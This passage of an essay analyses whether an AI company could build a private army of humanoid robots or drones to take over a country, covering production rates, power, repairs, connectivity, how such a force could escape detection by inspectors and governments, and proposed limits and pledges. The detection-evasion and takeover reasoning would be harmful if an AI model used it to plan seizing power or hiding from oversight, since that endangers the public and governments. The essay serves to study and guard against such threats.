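| 2.5 years | MacAskill and Moorhouse's factories | 14 years |

The faster rates are doubtful for the next few years. No humanoid robot yet does the work of five people, and a company doubling its output every few months would soon run short of motors, batteries and buyers. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports forecasts of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 by 2030. If both are yearly totals, shipments would double about every 16 months.

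A single large factory could change this. Tesla is aiming for a capacity of one million robots a year at its plant in Fremont, California, and Musk expects large-scale production around the end of 2027 (EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026)). A million robots would take 19 years to build at the 1,000 a week that managers hoped to reach by the end of 2026, and 50 weeks at their eventual goal of 20,000 a week. Musk has often missed his production dates, and Tesla's official update in October gave no output target (EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026)).

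### A million workers or a million soldiers?

Amazon said in July 2025 that it had put its millionth robot to work in its warehouses. The US armed forces do not have many more people than that, yet nobody treated the robots as a threat to the United States. Most of Amazon's robots are wheeled units that carry shelves or packages across a flat floor and cannot climb stairs.

Humanoid robots with good hands would be more worrying, since they could use tools, vehicles and perhaps weapons made for people. They would still need the weapons, and a company could not buy enough of them without attracting attention. The company might make them instead, which is why the fifth step in Forethought's scenario matters so much.

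An army of robots also needs electricity. Suppose each robot uses 500 watts on average and carries a battery that lasts four hours. A million of them would draw 500 megawatts, about half as much as a one-gigawatt data centre, which a large AI company could manage. Getting the power to them would be harder. Soldiers can march for a day on what they carry, but these robots would have to return to a charger or a stock of batteries several times a day, and the government could cut off the chargers.

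Repairs would be a bigger burden. If each robot worked 16 hours a day and broke down once every 500 hours, the company would need to make 32,000 repairs a day. Other robots might do them, as long as spare parts kept arriving.

Robots that get their instructions from a data centre stop receiving them when the connection fails. Armies can jam the connection, and governments can order mobile networks to shut down. Robots could carry their AI with them, with some loss of intelligence and battery life, or use a satellite network if the company owned one. SpaceX owns one, which is another reason Musk's companies are a special case.

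The force would therefore depend on factories, chargers, warehouses and data centres. The company would have to defend them, and the army would know where most of them were. In the Gulf, three drones took three data centres offline. A state would hesitate to bomb a factory in its own suburbs, but it could surround one, cut the power and wait.

The company could avoid some of these problems by selling the robots. If a million of them were in other people's homes and workplaces, their owners would pay to charge them, and the army would have no warehouse to surround. If the company could still change their software remotely, it would have vendor control over machines across the country, many of them close to officials and soldiers. The robots would be unarmed, and owners could switch them off or lock them away once they knew what was happening, but the robots might cause enormous confusion for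 a few hours.

A company might not need close to a million machines. Forethought imagines small drones aimed at a few leaders, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that enormous numbers of insect-sized drones would fit in one aircraft hangar. Attacking the leadership takes the least force, but it is also the least likely to give the company control of a country. The people who killed Haiti's president in 2021 did not gain power, and the United States has a long line of lawful successors to its president. In Forethought's scenario, the chief executive avoids this problem by using thousands of drones to put down all opposition. The drones would have to defeat whatever remained of the armed forces and then police the whole country every day. Amodei thinks that millions or billions of armed drones, coordinated by very powerful AI, might be "an unbeatable army", but he mainly feared such an army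 in the hands of states, which could build it openly.

### Would anyone notice?

At present, a company would find it very hard to hide a private army of robots. Forethought acknowledges that building a large force today takes many people and a long time, and that officials would shut it down before it was dangerous. A robot factory needs planning permission, a large power connection and hundreds of suppliers. It also needs staff, and staff leak information. The Information learned Tesla's weekly output, its future targets and which parts kept breaking, even though Tesla had commercial reasons to keep all of that secret.

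Automation would remove many of these witnesses. If AI designs the robots and robots build them, no engineer will wonder why a household robot needs a certain part, and no factory worker will mention it to a friend. A company that makes its own parts also has fewer suppliers who might notice a strange order. But if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that the start would be gradual, the first stages would still involve people.

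Even people who track robots can get the number wrong. Estimates of world shipments of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 range from about 19,100, in TechNode's report, to nearly 25,000, in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body said China alone had shipped more than 40,000. The analysts may be counting different kinds of machine, and a government could demand a company's records, which analysts can't. Still, the highest count is at least double the lowest, even for robots that companies want to publicize.

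Detection is harder because the company would not need to hide its robots. It could advertise them, sell them and show ministers round the factory. It would have to hide only a plan, some weapon designs and perhaps a change to the software, none of which would appear in a satellite photograph. In Forethought's scenario, the chief executive may not even have a plan until the government threatens his company, so inspectors looking for a secret army a year earlier would have found only a successful manufacturer.

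### Would a government act in time?

A government could stop a private force most easily while it was small. Police could arrest the managers, a court could freeze the money, and soldiers could occupy the factory, as they occupied Montgomery Ward. But at that stage the force would look like a business. It would pay taxes and employ people, and the armed forces might be among its best customers. An American government would also have a reason to protect it, because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots and officials would badly want a domestic rival.

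Critch and Tsimerman guess that the issue would divide the parties, which is also plausible. In their scenario, authoritarian governments take over the robotics companies in their countries. Companies elsewhere then use the fear of those governments to ask for permission to arm. Anthropic benefited from a divided state, and a company building an army would too.

The faster a company's fleet grows, the more a government's delay matters. Suppose a government needs a year to notice a problem, investigate it and get a court order. A fleet that doubles once a year would be twice as large by then, and the police could probably still deal with it. One that doubles every three months would be 16 times as large. At that rate, a delay of several years, like Parliament's with the East India Company, would be far too long.

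However, governments often act on much weaker grounds than a private army. The Pentagon called Anthropic a risk to national security over two clauses in a contract. An official with credible evidence of weapons would have the support of the law, the army and nearly all of the public, so the company would have to avoid leaving such evidence for years. The main danger is that a company becomes able to build an army before anyone, including its own leaders, has decided that it should.

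### Limits and pledges

For that case, Forethought proposes that private companies should not research weapons that could enable a coup unless the government supervises them, and that auditors should test AI models for skill at military research. It also wants oversight of any factory that could quickly and quietly switch to making such weapons, whatever the owner built it for, and similar safeguards for large groups of general-purpose robots. Regulating what factories and robots could do is the right approach, but it would cover a lot of ordinary industry, because a capable enough robot factory could make almost anything. Inspectors would have to judge how quickly each factory could switch to weapons. A threshold based on the number of robots, or on how few people the factory needs, would be cruder but easier to enforce.

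Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there may be value in AI companies publicly committing not to do certain things, "such as privately building or stockpiling military hardware", and that they might write this into their corporate governance. He did not make such a commitment on Anthropic's behalf in that passage.

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and Unitree, made a related pledge not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. None of the six trains frontier AI models, and the pledge doesn't limit how many robots a company may own or who may command them. It is also hard to enforce once a robot has been sold. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back that looked very similar to one of Unitree's, and Unitree has said it doesn't sell to the military.

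AI companies have dropped promises about weapons before. OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google withdrew its 2018 commitment not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. Both changes concerned work for governments, which many people support, but they show how easily a company can revise a policy that only it controls. A clause in the company's charter would be harder to change, especially if an outside body had to agree.

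The term "military hardware" in Amodei's suggested pledge plainly includes missiles, but a warehouse full of unarmed humanoid robots would not break the pledge, and neither would a factory that could start making armed drones within a week. A stronger pledge would limit what the company could do with ordinary robots. For example, the company could promise that no one person can send an order to every robot at once, and that customers can refuse software updates and cut the power with a switch that no update can override.
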